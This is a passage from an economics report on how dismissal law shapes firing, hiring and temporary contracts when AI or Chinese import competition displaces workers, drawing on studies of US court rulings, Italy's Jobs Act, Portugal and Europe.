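If AI that can do the job is ten years away, the dismissal cost hardly affects the decision to hire, because the worker will probably have left by then and the firm heavily discounts a cost that far in the future. If it is two years away, the dismissal cost makes hiring a person about a third more expensive than the wage alone. The firm might then leave the post empty for two years, offer a fixed-term contract, or start using AI while it is still more expensive than a person.

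This helps explain why Bentolila and Bertola find a bigger effect on firing than on hiring. A firm must pay *F* in full when it dismisses someone, but when it hires someone, it may pay *F* many years later or never. This argument is sound for ordinary ups and downs in demand but weaker for a persistent shock that the firm can see coming, because *F* then matters nearly as much when the firm hires someone as when it dismisses them.

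The table overstates the effect for most new recruits, since severance usually builds up with service. Where workers can claim unfair dismissal only after a qualifying period, a firm that expects AI to take over a job before the period ends could hire someone at little legal risk. The United Kingdom will cut its period from two years to six months in January 2027, which will give employers much less time to do this. The design of the law therefore matters as well as its strictness, because protection from the first day discourages hiring more than protection that grows with time in the job.

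### Shrinking under a ban on dismissals

A high enough dismissal cost amounts to a ban. In the example, the firm would never dismiss the worker if *F* were above about $333,000, or 5.6 years' pay, even if the AI were free. It could still shrink by attrition. If a fraction *q* of the remaining staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, then after *n* years

share of posts shed = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

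If a firm of 100 people loses 10% of its staff each year and doesn't replace them, it has 90 after one year, 81 after two and 59 after five. By then it has cut 41% of its posts without dismissing anyone. If AI took over 35% of the firm's work, the share that Levy Yeyati assumes for the economy as a whole, the firm could remove the surplus posts through attrition alone in just over four years.

A ban would delay job losses most in firms that AI affects heavily, and barely at all in those where it affects a tenth or a fifth of the work. A call centre where AI could do 80% of the work would need 15 years of attrition to reduce its staff by that much. People also leave jobs that AI can't do, so a firm relying on attrition has to move staff from automated work into the vacated posts. If 30 of its 100 staff are translators and it can't use them elsewhere, only about 12 of them will have gone after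 five years.

Attrition also slows when jobs are scarce, since people hold on to theirs. At 5% attrition a year, the firm would shed only 23% of its posts in five years. Bentolila and Bertola cite lower attrition after the first oil shock as one reason European employment behaved as it did at the time. If many firms stopped hiring because of AI, a ban would constrain the firm more than it does in the main example.

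### A simulated job market

The calculations above cover one firm, so they can't show what happens when dismissed workers compete with job seekers for the same vacancies. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates this with 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, each starting with eight posts. AI systems enter the market and apply for jobs as workers do. Firms pick the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and open new posts when they expect them to be profitable. Wages are fixed.

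Each firm dismisses a human when the wage saving over 12 periods exceeds the dismissal cost:

(*w* − *c*) × 12 > *F*

Here *w* is the wage per period. This rule is close to the one derived above, but it uses a fixed horizon of 12 periods instead of interest and the quit rate. Fofanah ran each version of the simulation 30 times and compared it with matching runs without AI.

In the main version, AI cost 70% of the human wage, and 12.2 fewer people ended up in work. When Fofanah raised the dismissal cost until firms dismissed nobody, people still lost 5.0 of those jobs, because AI applicants took openings that people would otherwise have filled. Dismissals accounted for the other 7.2. Firms dismissed about 22 people in each run, and 94% of them found work again at some point, but they competed with other job seekers for it.

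The split between hiring and dismissals depends a good deal on the assumptions. Demand elasticity in the next table is the percentage rise in sales when a firm cuts its price by 1%. The more elastic demand is, the more firms expand when AI lowers their costs.

| Demand elasticity | AI cost as a share of the wage | Fewer people in work | Lost through hiring | Lost through dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
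| 1.5 | 70% | 21.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| 2.0 | 70% | 12.2 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 27.7 | 27.7 | 0 |

At an elasticity of 4, only 2.2 fewer people end up in work, so the growth of firms can matter more than any dismissal rule. In the last row, AI costs exactly as much as a human, so no firm gains by dismissing anyone. Yet more than twice as many jobs disappear as in the main version, all of them through hiring, because firms have little reason to expand and AI applicants still take many of the openings. When AI is cheaper, firms expand and some of the new posts go to people.

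That last result depends on AI applying for jobs in a way that real software does not. In the simulation there is always another AI applicant, and it sees every vacancy at once, while people find openings slowly. The result barely changes when each AI system sends one application per period instead of five. But a real firm normally has to decide to buy an AI system and then fit it into its work, and it has little reason to if a person costs the same. Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised and says the results "put no numbers on real markets". The 5.0 and 7.2 show that both channels can operate together, but they are not a forecast that a ban would save 59% of jobs.

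The simulation probably also overstates how well a ban on dismissals protects jobs. Its firms consider the dismissal cost when deciding whether to replace a worker, but not when opening posts or choosing applicants. The ban therefore doesn't make them less willing to hire people. If firms took the cost into account when hiring, as they do in Bentolila and Bertola's model, they would hire fewer people under the ban, and more than 5.0 of the jobs would be lost.

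## What changes in dismissal law did to firing and hiring

The better evidence on whether dismissal costs reduce firing more than hiring comes from changes in dismissal law that applied to some employers but not others in the same country. US state courts and Italian governments have both made such changes. Theory doesn't settle the question, and neither do comparisons between countries, because countries differ in much more than their dismissal laws.

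### US courts limit dismissal at will

US employers could traditionally dismiss workers at will, meaning without notice, compensation or a reason. In the 1970s and 1980s, courts in most states created exceptions, at different times. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) used monthly survey data from 1978 to 1999 to measure how employment changed after each ruling.

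They used a method called difference-in-differences. In states with a new ruling, they measured how the share of people in work changed between the two years before the ruling and the second and third years after it, then subtracted the change over the same period in states without a new ruling. For example, if the share rose from 70% to 70.8% in states with a ruling and from 70% to 72% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a loss of 1.2 percentage points, or 1.7% of employment.

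| Exception | Dismissals it restricts | States | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied contract | Those without good cause, if the employer had implied that jobs were secure, for example in a staff handbook | 41 | −1.6% to −1.7% |
| Public policy | Those that punish acts such as jury service or reporting an employer's wrongdoing | 43 | −0.1% to −0.2%, not statistically significant |
| Good faith | Mainly those timed to deprive a worker of a promised benefit, such as a sales commission | 11 | −0.4% to −0.6%, not statistically significant |

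Across all their checks, Autor, Donohue and Schwab estimated the effect of the implied-contract exception at between 0.8% and 1.7% of employment, and they found no effect on wages. This exception mattered most, probably because it could cover a firm's whole workforce, whereas the other two restricted only a few kinds of dismissal.

With about 160 million people on US payrolls today, an effect of that size would mean 1.3 to 2.7 million fewer jobs. Goldman Sachs attributes a loss of just under 200,000 jobs to AI over a year. But the estimate covers one legal doctrine at a time when employers didn't know how courts would apply it. Trade journals for personnel managers often exaggerated the risk, and the early effects faded within about five years.

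Women, younger workers and the less educated lost most in the first few years. These groups change jobs often, so they suffer more when firms hire less. Four to seven years after a ruling, the loss was greater among older and more educated workers, who are the most likely to sue. The result for older workers seems to conflict with OECD research, cited by TUAC, that links stronger job protection to higher employment in that group.

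Autor, Donohue and Schwab measured only how many people had jobs, so their results can't separate hiring from firing. But they cite two other findings that point to hiring. After courts adopted the exceptions, unemployed people became less likely to be hired, and employers used more temporary-agency staff.

Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007), in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, studied the same rulings using annual records of US private workplaces from 1976 to 1999. After a state adopted the good-faith exception, year-to-year changes in manufacturing employment became 5–12% smaller. Increases and decreases both shrank, with no detectable difference in how much. This is some of the most direct evidence that employment protection reduces expansion and contraction about equally. However, the data cover only net changes, so a plant that dismisses ten people and hires ten others appears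 unchanged.

Much of the effect came from a 7–8% drop in the number of new manufacturing plants, or about 9,000 fewer, while closures did not change. Among some 5,700 mostly large plants that operated throughout the period, employment changes became only 1.5–4.5% smaller, and that estimate was barely statistically significant. The effect peaked about three years after a ruling and was undetectable after six.

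Autor, Kerr and Kugler call their results tentative. Manufacturing employment grew implausibly fast in states that had adopted the good-faith exception, so something else was probably happening there too. The two US studies also differ on which exception mattered. The implied-contract exception reduced employment without making it steadier. Manufacturing employment did become steadier under the good-faith exception, but overall employment did not clearly fall. If dismissal costs worked as the theory describes, both exceptions would at least have made employment steadier. The rulings are therefore better evidence that employers respond to dismissal law than of how strongly they respond.

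### Italy's 15-employee threshold

Until 2015, Italian courts could order a firm with more than 15 employees to reinstate a permanent worker it had dismissed unfairly. They did so only about 3,000 times in a typical year, but a dismissal could cost the firm up to 36 months' pay in total, even for a recent recruit. Smaller firms owed at most six months' pay. Researchers can therefore compare firms of nearly the same size, in the same economy, under different laws.

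Boeri and Garibaldi (2019), in *A Tale of Comprehensive Labor Market Reforms*, summarise earlier work on this threshold. When Italy tightened the rules for small firms, their layoffs fell relative to those of larger firms. Firms just below the threshold were about two percentage points less likely to grow, presumably because an extra employee would bring them under the stricter law. Kugler and Pica, cited by Autor, Kerr and Kugler, found that fewer small firms started up after Italy raised dismissal costs in 1990. As in the United States, protection reduced layoffs but also discouraged job creation.

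Italy then loosened the law with the Jobs Act. From March 2015, new permanent employees in firms above the threshold had no right to reinstatement after most unfair dismissals. Instead, they were entitled to compensation, which rose from four months' pay in their first two years to 24 months' pay after 12 years. Existing employees kept their old rights. The reform replaced a large, uncertain cost from early in the job with one that started small and grew with tenure, which should make firms more willing to hire.

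The government had introduced a hiring subsidy two months earlier, which made it harder to isolate the effect of the reform. Employers who hired a permanent worker were exempt from up to €8,060 a year in social security contributions for three years. Boeri and Garibaldi tried to separate the effects of the two policies using monthly records for about 62,000 firms that had between ten and 20 employees at some point before the reform.

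Permanent hiring was almost 30% higher in early 2015 than in the same months of the previous two years. In December 2015, just before the government cut the subsidy, it was nearly six times its usual December level, and in 2016 it fell back to roughly its earlier level. Small firms responded more than large ones, although dismissal law had changed only for large firms. This suggests that the subsidy caused most of the extra hiring.

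Dismissals rose moderately after March 2015, but only in the larger firms, and they stayed higher after the subsidy shrank. Easier dismissal law probably caused some of this rise. Firms that hire more people usually dismiss more too, but increased hiring can't fully explain the rise, because small firms increased their hiring more than larger firms did and their dismissals did not rise.

The reform's effect on hiring is much less certain. An earlier version of the work, Boeri and Garibaldi's *Graded Security and Labor Market Mobility* (2018), reported that permanent hiring rose by more than 60% in larger firms relative to smaller ones, and dismissals by about 50%. If both numbers were right, the reform would have increased hiring and firing by similar proportions. But the 2019 paper, which classified firms by their size before the reform, found that small firms had the stronger hiring response.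 The later result looks more reliable, because the earlier paper at one point describes its comparison group as firms that stayed below the threshold throughout. That would leave out small firms that hired enough people to cross it, and so exaggerate the relative rise in hiring at larger firms.

Two other studies that Boeri and Garibaldi describe found that the new contract had a positive but modest effect on hiring. Sestito and Viviano attributed about 40% of permanent hires in the Veneto region to the subsidy and 5% to the new contract, though their study covered only the contract's first few months. Leonardi and Nannicini attributed about a quarter of the two policies' combined effect to the new contract. A third study, by Fana and colleagues, used national data from the first months of the reform and found no effect on employment growth.

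The Jobs Act may also have made some workers less willing to change jobs, because those who kept the old protection would lose it by moving to a new employer. In their 2018 paper, Boeri and Garibaldi found that the share of hiring that came from direct job-to-job moves was about 8% lower among these workers than among others. Job protection that workers can't take with them therefore slows attrition.

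In the OECD working paper *Job protection deregulation, productivity and the distribution of income in Italy*, Ciminelli and Franco (2025) used the same threshold to find out who gained from the reform. Productivity in firms above it was on average 1% higher, relative to smaller firms, in each of the next five years. The gap was a steady 1%, although TUAC describes it as an increase of 1% a year, which could suggest a total of 5%. Over the same five years, the share of these firms' income that went to workers fell by 0.7 percentage points.

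Suppose a firm produces €100 of value and pays its staff €60. If output rises to €101 and the workers' share falls to 59.3%, the staff receive about €59.90, so in this example the owners get the whole gain. The old law therefore lowered productivity slightly, and the workers who lost its protection got little or nothing in return.

### How firms adjust through temporary contracts

Suppose a firm with 80 permanent employees and 20 people on one-year contracts needs 15 fewer people. Dismissing 15 permanent employees would cost $900,000, at $60,000 each, whereas letting 15 temporary contracts expire would cost almost nothing. If the firm chooses the cheaper option, the 15% staff cut falls entirely on temporary staff, 75% of whom lose their jobs.

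When a temporary contract ends and the work continues, the same difference in cost affects whether the firm makes the worker permanent, taking on a possible dismissal cost, or replaces them with another temporary recruit. In the previous section's example, the expected dismissal cost was $24,100 if the firm thought AI would take over the post in five years, and $41,700 if it thought this would happen in two. The firm would offer a permanent contract only if the experienced worker were worth at least that much more than a replacement. Firms that expect to automate a job might therefore stop offering permanent contracts for it years before the technology is ready.

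A government widens this gap if it makes temporary contracts easier to use but leaves the rules for permanent ones unchanged, which economists call a two-tier reform. According to Boeri and Garibaldi, most European reforms of job protection in the two decades before the Jobs Act were of this type. The number of temporary workers grew as a result, above all in southern Europe, while the protection of permanent staff hardly changed. Firms hire more readily on contracts that are easy to end, but they also end more of them, so total employment does not necessarily rise. TUAC cites research showing that many temporary workers move from one short contract to the next without reaching a permanent job.

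A two-tier market can also develop without any reform of temporary contracts, as the growth of US agency work shows. After court rulings made it riskier to dismiss direct employees, employers turned to agency workers, whom everyone understood to be short-term.

### The gap between contracts and the level of protection

TUAC argues that the gap in protection between permanent and temporary contracts creates outsiders. If so, a government can narrow the gap by weakening protection in permanent contracts, as Italy did in 2015, or by restricting temporary ones, as Spain did in 2021.

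The Italian reform had little effect on temporary hiring. Boeri and Garibaldi suggest that two effects cancelled out: some firms offered permanent contracts in place of temporary ones, while others hired more temporary workers as a trial because making a good one permanent had become cheaper. Many more temporary workers became permanent in 2015, but the largest jump came when the subsidy began, before dismissal law changed.

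Spain's reform looks more successful. The share of employees on temporary contracts fell from about a quarter to around 15–16% after 2021, which supports TUAC's view that a country can reduce temporary work without making permanent staff easier to dismiss. TUAC also cites a Dutch study in which tighter rules on temporary contracts helped more people move into permanent jobs.

The fall in temporary contracts does not prove that Spanish jobs now last longer. A worker who loses a permanent job after eight months is hardly better off than one whose temporary contract ends after the same time, since a recent recruit has usually built up little severance pay. Spain was also recovering from the pandemic in these years, which gave employers more reason to offer secure jobs anyway. Data on how long new jobs last would be a better test than contract type.

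TUAC's argument is strongest for people who already have a temporary job and much weaker for people with no job. If the firm in the example could not use temporary contracts, all 100 of its employees would be permanent, 15 more than it needed. Dismissing those 15 would still cost $900,000, so the firm would probably stop filling vacancies until enough people had left. Restricting temporary contracts would protect the 15 people whose contracts would have expired, but 15 people looking for work would miss out on jobs. Some of them would be new entrants, for whom a temporary contract might have been a way into work.

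The unions have evidence that weaker protection does not help people find work. TUAC cites research by Francesconi and Sonedda, since published as *Does Weaker Employment Protection Lower the Cost of Job Loss?* (2026), on a 2012 Italian reform that made dismissal easier. After the reform, people who lost their jobs were less likely to be hired again and earned less when they were. Young and vulnerable workers were especially affected. If easier dismissal made firms much more willing to hire, these workers should have found jobs faster. This is a serious problem for the view that job protection keeps people without jobs from being hired, but the finding comes from a single reform, and the US evidence on unemployed job seekers points the other way.

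### Whether fewer hires cancel out fewer dismissals

TUAC cites the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2020*, among other sources, to support its claim that the two effects largely cancel out. Bassanini, Nunziata and Venn also see little evidence that dismissal law affects total employment in *Job protection legislation and productivity growth in OECD countries*. Two of the three worked at the OECD.

The largest count of research findings is a meta-analysis by Brancaccio and colleagues, summarised in *The Effects of Labour Laws on Productivity, Employment, Unemployment* (Deakin and Pourkermani, 2026). Of the 53 papers it covers, published between 1990 and 2019, 28% supported the view that job protection reduces employment or raises unemployment, 51% contradicted it, and the rest were inconclusive. Brancaccio and colleagues reached the same conclusion after allowing for journals' possible preference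 for results that fit existing theory.

These percentages show that economists have not established that job protection causes unemployment, but they don't rule out an effect, because a count gives a weak study of many countries the same weight as a careful study of one reform. An effect as small as the 0.8–1.7% that Autor, Donohue and Schwab found would be easy to miss in a comparison of countries whose employment rates differ by ten points or more.

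Deakin and Pourkermani go further and find that stronger labour law in the United Kingdom was followed by higher employment and lower unemployment. They use a University of Cambridge index that scores 40 kinds of labour rule from 0 to 1, and estimate how the economy responded after more than 70 legal changes between 1970 and 2022. About half strengthened protection and half weakened it.

This is weak evidence about dismissal law, because the statistically clear result comes from limits on working time. For dismissal law alone, Deakin and Pourkermani could not rule out an effect of zero, and they had little to measure because British dismissal protection has barely changed since the mid-1970s. The timing is also weak evidence of cause. Labour law weakened in the 1980s, when unemployment was high, and strengthened from the mid-1990s, when unemployment was falling, but recessions and recoveries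 could explain much of that pattern.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the unions' claim. Job protection reduces both dismissals and hiring, and its effect on total employment is probably small. The two reductions may not be equal, however. The Italian data show a clearer response in dismissals than in hiring, and the US rulings on implied contracts seem to have reduced employment modestly.

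The balance between fewer dismissals and fewer hires may also be different for AI. In ordinary times, many dismissals create a vacancy. A firm that dismisses five people for poor work usually hires five others, so a law that prevents those dismissals also prevents five hires, and total employment stays about the same. When AI takes over ten posts, the firm dismisses ten people and replaces none of them, so preventing those dismissals could leave employment ten higher than it would have been.

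The law saves ten jobs for the time being if the firm fills its other vacancies as usual. If the firm instead leaves them unfilled and shrinks by attrition, the law saves none, and job seekers bear the whole loss. The reforms in Italy and the United States can't show which is more likely, because neither coincided with a lasting fall in demand for the work that the protected employees did.

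## The China shock in countries with strong and weak job protection

The surge of Chinese exports from the 1990s, which economists call the China shock, brought a lasting fall in demand for certain kinds of work. It reached countries with strict dismissal laws and countries with lenient ones at about the same time. China's share of the world's goods exports rose from 0.9% in 1980 to 13.6% in 2015, according to *Trade and inequality in Europe and the US* (Dorn and Levell, 2024). Most of the growth came in the 1990s and 2000s, when market reforms made Chinese factories far more productive.

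The China shock is the nearest precedent for displacement by AI because the lost work did not come back. Import growth slowed after 2007, but in 2019 the US areas that had faced the most Chinese competition were still losing factory jobs relative to other areas. Many other employers also kept hiring during the China shock, unlike in a recession.

### Isolating the effect of Chinese competition

Import figures alone are a poor measure of the shock. If Americans start buying more furniture, Chinese imports and the sales of US furniture makers may both rise, making the imports look harmless. Researchers avoid this problem by using China's sales to other countries. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a study of US workers and local job markets from 2000 to 2019, uses the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Denmark and Japan. If Chinese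 furniture sales jump in all of them, the cause is more likely to be a change in China than a change in American tastes.

They then calculate how exposed each area was:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a share of the US market)

If furniture makers provide 20% of a town's jobs, and Chinese furniture imports grow by 10% of the US market, furniture adds two percentage points to the town's exposure. A town with just as many factory jobs, but in an industry where China hardly competes, would have exposure close to zero. Comparing the two towns shows how much worse the exposed one did, but not the effects that reached both equally, such as cheaper consumer goods.

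### Job loss and job finding in 14 European countries

Aghelmaleki, Bachmann and Stiebale (2022), in *The China Shock, Employment Protection, and European Jobs*, tested whether dismissal law changed how Chinese import competition affected jobs. They used labour force surveys from 14 European countries between 1998 and 2007. The data include about 3.3 million observations of people who had a job a year earlier and 298,000 of people who had been unemployed. They measured each occupation's exposure as the ratio of Chinese imports to domestic production in the industries that employ it. To isolate the effect of Chinese supply, they predicted each occupation's exposure from its 1998 level and the later growth of Chinese exports to Europe as a whole.

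In an average year, 3% of people with jobs became unemployed and 27% of unemployed people found work. When imports rose by one percentage point of domestic production, the risk of losing a job went up by 0.19 to 0.28 points and the chance of finding one fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points. One point is a very large rise for this sample, since average exposure across all workers, many of them in services, was only about 0.09%.

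Aghelmaleki and colleagues then combined exposure with the OECD's score for dismissal law. The table shows the estimated effects of a one-point rise in imports at each end of the scale.

| | Very lenient law | Very strict law |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in an employed person's risk of becoming unemployed | More than 1.5 points | Almost none |
| Fall in an unemployed person's chance of finding work | About 2.2 points | More than 3 points |

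Strict law therefore seems to have protected people who had jobs and hurt those who did not. Estimates for individual countries fit this pattern. In the United Kingdom, which had the most lenient law in the sample, Chinese imports raised job losses but had no clear effect on job finding. In Germany, Italy and Spain, the imports mainly reduced job finding.

The evidence of harm to the unemployed is firmer than the evidence that job protection shields people in work. The shielding effect is statistically significant only in the version of the estimate that isolates Chinese supply, and it loses significance when the countries are split into a stricter and a more lenient group. The harm to the unemployed appears in that split with or without the correction for Chinese supply, and the coefficient is nearly three times as large for the stricter group as for the more lenient one.

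If both estimates are right, though, protection reduced the total loss of employment as well as shifting some of it to jobseekers, because far more people have jobs than are looking for one. Take 1,000 people, of whom 900 work and 100 are unemployed. Under very lenient law, a one-point rise in imports would put about 14 of the 900 out of work and keep about two of the 100 from finding a job. Under very strict law, it would put hardly any of the 900 out of work and keep about three of the 100 from finding a job. Employment would therefore fall by about 16 people under lenient law and about three under strict law.

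This sum probably overstates the benefit of job protection. It relies on the less certain estimate, and the surveys miss some of the ways firms shrink. Aghelmaleki and colleagues could not track people who moved straight from one job to another. Because they measured exposure by occupation, they probably also missed most people looking for a first job, who lose out when factories shrink by not replacing workers who leave.

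*Can labour market institutions mitigate the China syndrome*, a study of European regions between 1997 and 2006, suggests instead that rigid labour markets did not preserve factory jobs. Chinese imports reduced manufacturing's share of employment more in regions where workers faced greater obstacles to changing jobs. But the study infers those obstacles from involuntary job moves, so they may reflect much more than dismissal law.

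Job protection made the biggest difference for the workers most at risk from imports. Where protection was weak, a one-point rise in imports increased the risk of unemployment by about 0.7 points for low-skilled workers, and by nearly as much for workers aged 55 to 64. Where protection was strong, the effect on low-skilled workers was too small to distinguish from zero.

Strict dismissal law also seems to have slowed the move out of manufacturing. Chinese imports made unemployed people more likely to take a job in services, but the effect was weaker where dismissal law was strict, perhaps because service firms there were also reluctant to hire.

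Union agreements may have had a similar effect to dismissal law. Aghelmaleki's doctoral thesis, *Chinese Imports, Offshoring, Technology, and European Workers*, found that across 20 European countries, offshoring (moving part of a firm's production abroad) caused fewer job losses where collective agreements covered more of the workforce. But in the countries with higher coverage, offshoring also reduced unemployed people's chances of finding work.

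### Portugal, where firms closed or cut temporary staff

Portugal had the second-strictest dismissal law in the OECD, after Turkey. To dismiss a worker, a firm with more than 20 employees had to give the worker and the union a detailed written explanation, interview witnesses the worker chose, and wait for a court to rule. It also owed a month's pay for each year of service, with a minimum of three months.

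*The China Shock and Employment in Portuguese Firms* (Branstetter, Kovak and colleagues, 2019) matched the staff records of 9,261 mostly manufacturing firms with data on what each firm produced and where it sold its products, to measure how much Chinese competition each firm faced in Portugal, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. The five foreign markets bought about 70% of Portugal's goods exports. The study used China's gains in the US market to isolate the effect of Chinese supply. Chinese competition hurt Portuguese firms in their export markets, where they sold much the same goods as China, but had little effect within Portugal.

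| | 1995–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that survived the period | 90.5% | 80.9% |
| Effect of average export competition on survival | −0.5 points | None detectable |
| Effect on the wage bill of surviving firms | None detectable | −1.2% |

In the first period, exposed firms that stayed open did not measurably cut jobs, hours or pay. But exposed firms were more likely to close, and at average exposure Chinese competition explains about one closure in 20. Branstetter and colleagues conclude that the law left many firms no other way to adjust. They urge caution about these early results, because China's gains in the US market were a weak predictor of its gains in Portugal's export markets at the time.

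US employers could dismiss workers easily, yet Autor and colleagues note that Chinese competition eliminated American jobs largely through factory closures. Closures alone therefore don't show that Portuguese law was to blame. The better evidence for the law's effect is that surviving Portuguese firms hardly changed their workforce. But permanent contracts didn't protect workers whose employers shut down.

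After 2000, exposed firms were no longer more likely to close. They cut jobs instead, 93% of them temporary, while hours and hourly pay stayed the same. Temporary contracts had spread from 10% of Portuguese jobs in 1995 to 22% in 2007, so firms had many more workers they could let go cheaply. The estimates imply that a firm with 100 employees lost between four and five jobs if it faced more competition than 95% of other firms.

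The estimated effect on permanent jobs is close to zero but imprecise. The data are also consistent with a cut in permanent jobs almost as large as the cut in temporary ones. Either way, temporary staff's share of the losses was far larger than their share of all jobs, which was only about a fifth.

It is harder to tell whether temporary contracts saved firms from closing. Average competition in the export markets was 2.7 times as high in the second period, and Portugal could no longer devalue its currency to help exporters because it had joined the euro in 1999. Both changes should have led to more closures, so it is more striking that closures didn't increase, but comparing two periods in one country can't establish why.

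If Branstetter and colleagues are right, Portugal's permanent workers were secure partly because their employers also had temporary workers. This is a problem for the unions' proposal to keep dismissal law strict and also restrict temporary contracts. A country that did both would protect more of its workers in normal times, but during a persistent shock its firms might end up in the same position as Portuguese exporters in the late 1990s.

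### Recovery in the United States

The United States shows the effects of a persistent shock where the law gives workers little protection. Autor and colleagues compare areas whose exposure differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average area and one in the most exposed sixth. The first three rows of the table are in percentage points of the working-age population in 2000.

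| Difference in the more exposed area | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job | −1.4 points | About −1 point |

Manufacturing employed 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, so the loss by 2019 was about one factory job in seven. Employers outside manufacturing replaced only about 60% of the lost factory jobs in the first ten years. They then grew quickly, and by 2019 exposed areas had gained more jobs than other areas. But the working-age population of exposed areas had grown even faster, so a smaller share of it was employed.

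Most of the new jobs went to people who had not lost the old ones. Many of these workers had been under 18 in 2000, and many others were immigrants in their first US job. About three-quarters of the net gain in employment went to women. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and all of the net growth was in industries that pay relatively little for a given level of skill.

People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did less well. Ten years later, those in exposed areas were about one percentage point less likely to have a job than manufacturing workers elsewhere. The gap had mostly closed by 2019, but the study excludes people once they turn 65, so by then it no longer included some of those who never worked again. Many of those who found work had moved to lower-paying industries. Manufacturing workers from exposed areas were also less likely than those elsewhere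 to have taken a job in another part of the country, although economists had expected people to leave areas that were losing jobs.

Over the whole period, manufacturing employment fell mainly because fewer young people without degrees took factory jobs. This is surprising in a country where employers could dismiss people at little cost. But over 19 years, a large part of any workforce retires or moves on, so even firms that are free to dismiss staff do much of their shrinking by not hiring. Strict dismissal law can change who loses in the first few years of a persistent shock, but it probably has much less influence on who has lost after 20 years.

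### Denmark and Germany

Denmark also makes individual dismissals fairly easy, but it gives people who lose their jobs much more income support and retraining than the United States does. The European Union phased out its textile import quotas in the early 2000s. In a study that Dorn and Levell describe, Danish textile workers with no more than a high-school education still lost a great deal of pay and working time between 2002 and 2010, while those with a college education had no significant losses. Unemployment rose most among workers whose vocational training applied only to manufacturing.

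Adjustment seems to have been slow in both countries. Dorn and Levell cite a simulation of the Danish labour market in which the prices of manufactured goods fall permanently by 10%. It takes nearly a decade for 90% of the resulting moves between industries to happen, partly because changing industry costs a worker between 10% and 19% of a year's earnings. In a US simulation of a 30% tariff cut, it took eight years for 95% of the adjustment to happen. The two models differ too much for a close comparison, but neither is evidence that easy dismissal leads to a quick recovery.

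Germany had stricter dismissal law than the United Kingdom and had much smaller losses than either the UK or the United States, mainly because of its exports. Formerly communist Eastern Europe opened to trade at about the same time as China, and by 2008 Germany traded about three times as much with it as with China. In German regions, each extra €1,000 of imports per worker from Eastern Europe over a decade reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing by 0.97 percentage points. Each extra €1,000 of exports per worker raised it by 0.90 points. Exports grew more than imports, so manufacturing gained jobs overall, but workers in industries facing the new competition still lost earnings.

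### Job protection, exports and support for workers

Exports to China probably explain more of the difference in total job losses between countries than dismissal law does. Imports from China grew similarly in the United States and seven large Western European economies, from less than 0.3% of GDP in 1990 to between 0.8% and 2.4% in 2007. Exports to China varied far more. Manufacturing lost the most jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom, where exports to China hardly grew, and fewer in Germany and Switzerland, where they grew strongly.

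The United States and the United Kingdom also have some of the weakest job protection, so simply comparing them with Germany would attribute the effect of exports to dismissal law. Switzerland helps to separate the two effects, because its losses were limited even though dismissing staff is fairly easy there too.

Dismissal law also doesn't explain why other industries made up for some of the lost factory jobs in certain countries, such as Spain and Norway. In France, Italy, Germany and the United States, areas that faced Chinese competition lost some jobs outside manufacturing too, at least in the early years. Spain and France had different outcomes even though both have strict dismissal law.

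The 14-country study is less open to this objection. Aghelmaleki and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for exports to China and the reach of collective agreements. But they did not check whether unemployment benefits or retraining changed the effect of Chinese imports. If countries with strict dismissal law also did less to help unemployed people back into work, that would explain some of the harm they attribute to the law.

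Support for displaced workers also appears to have limits, since it may have softened Danish textile workers' losses but did not prevent them. Dorn and Levell still argue that helping displaced workers and depressed areas would do more good than tariffs, because consumers of all incomes gained from cheaper imports while the losses fell on particular groups of workers and regions.

### From factories to offices

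Firms respond to a persistent shock by hiring less, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. They hired fewer unemployed people in Europe under strict law and fewer young people in the United States under lenient law. Portuguese firms reduced their temporary staff, which they could do partly by not replacing people whose contracts ended. If AI follows the same course, its effects should appear early among new entrants to the workforce and people on short contracts.

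There is also some direct evidence on technology. Aghelmaleki found that computing and communication technology reduced the share of middle-wage jobs in nine European countries, but by less where dismissal law was stricter. This result concerns the mix of jobs, so it doesn't show whether more people were in work where the law was stricter.

One large difference between the China shock and AI displacement is geography. Chinese imports hit towns that depended on particular factories, and the damage spread to local shops and suppliers. Dorn and Levell report that people in exposed areas of the United States and the United Kingdom earned less even if their own industry faced no Chinese competition. AI reaches office work in many places at once, so fewer towns may lose their main employer. But displaced office workers would also have less to gain by moving to another city, though this may matter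 less than it seems because few displaced factory workers moved.

Job displacement may be more serious if AI affects many occupations at once. Danish textile employees with a college education escaped significant losses, presumably because other employers still wanted their skills. An accountant or a translator would find it harder to avoid such losses if AI reduced demand for several kinds of office work at the same time. Health care and education, which absorbed many workers in the exposed US areas, may keep growing, but the extra jobs in those US areas were in low-paying industries.

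Imports and AI also affect a firm's finances in opposite ways. Portuguese exporters were losing sales, so keeping surplus staff could ruin them. A firm that adopts AI to save money can better afford to keep people on for a few years. Job protection is therefore less likely to force it to close, unless competitors adopt AI first. A firm with strict obligations to its staff could then lose customers to a start-up with very few employees, which would put it in much the same position as a Portuguese exporter in 1998.

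The China shock was also smaller and slower than the displacement some forecasters expect from AI. Dorn and Levell cite one estimate that Chinese imports eliminated 1.4 million US manufacturing jobs between 1991 and 2011, and about 85% as many jobs in other industries, for a total of roughly 2.6 million. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace 15 million US workers in a decade, nearly six times as many in about half the time. US factory employment fell slowly enough that attrition could handle much of the decline. If AI displaced people much faster than they left voluntarily, the strictness of dismissal law would matter more than it did during the China shock.

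## Short-time work and temporary contracts in the 2008 crisis

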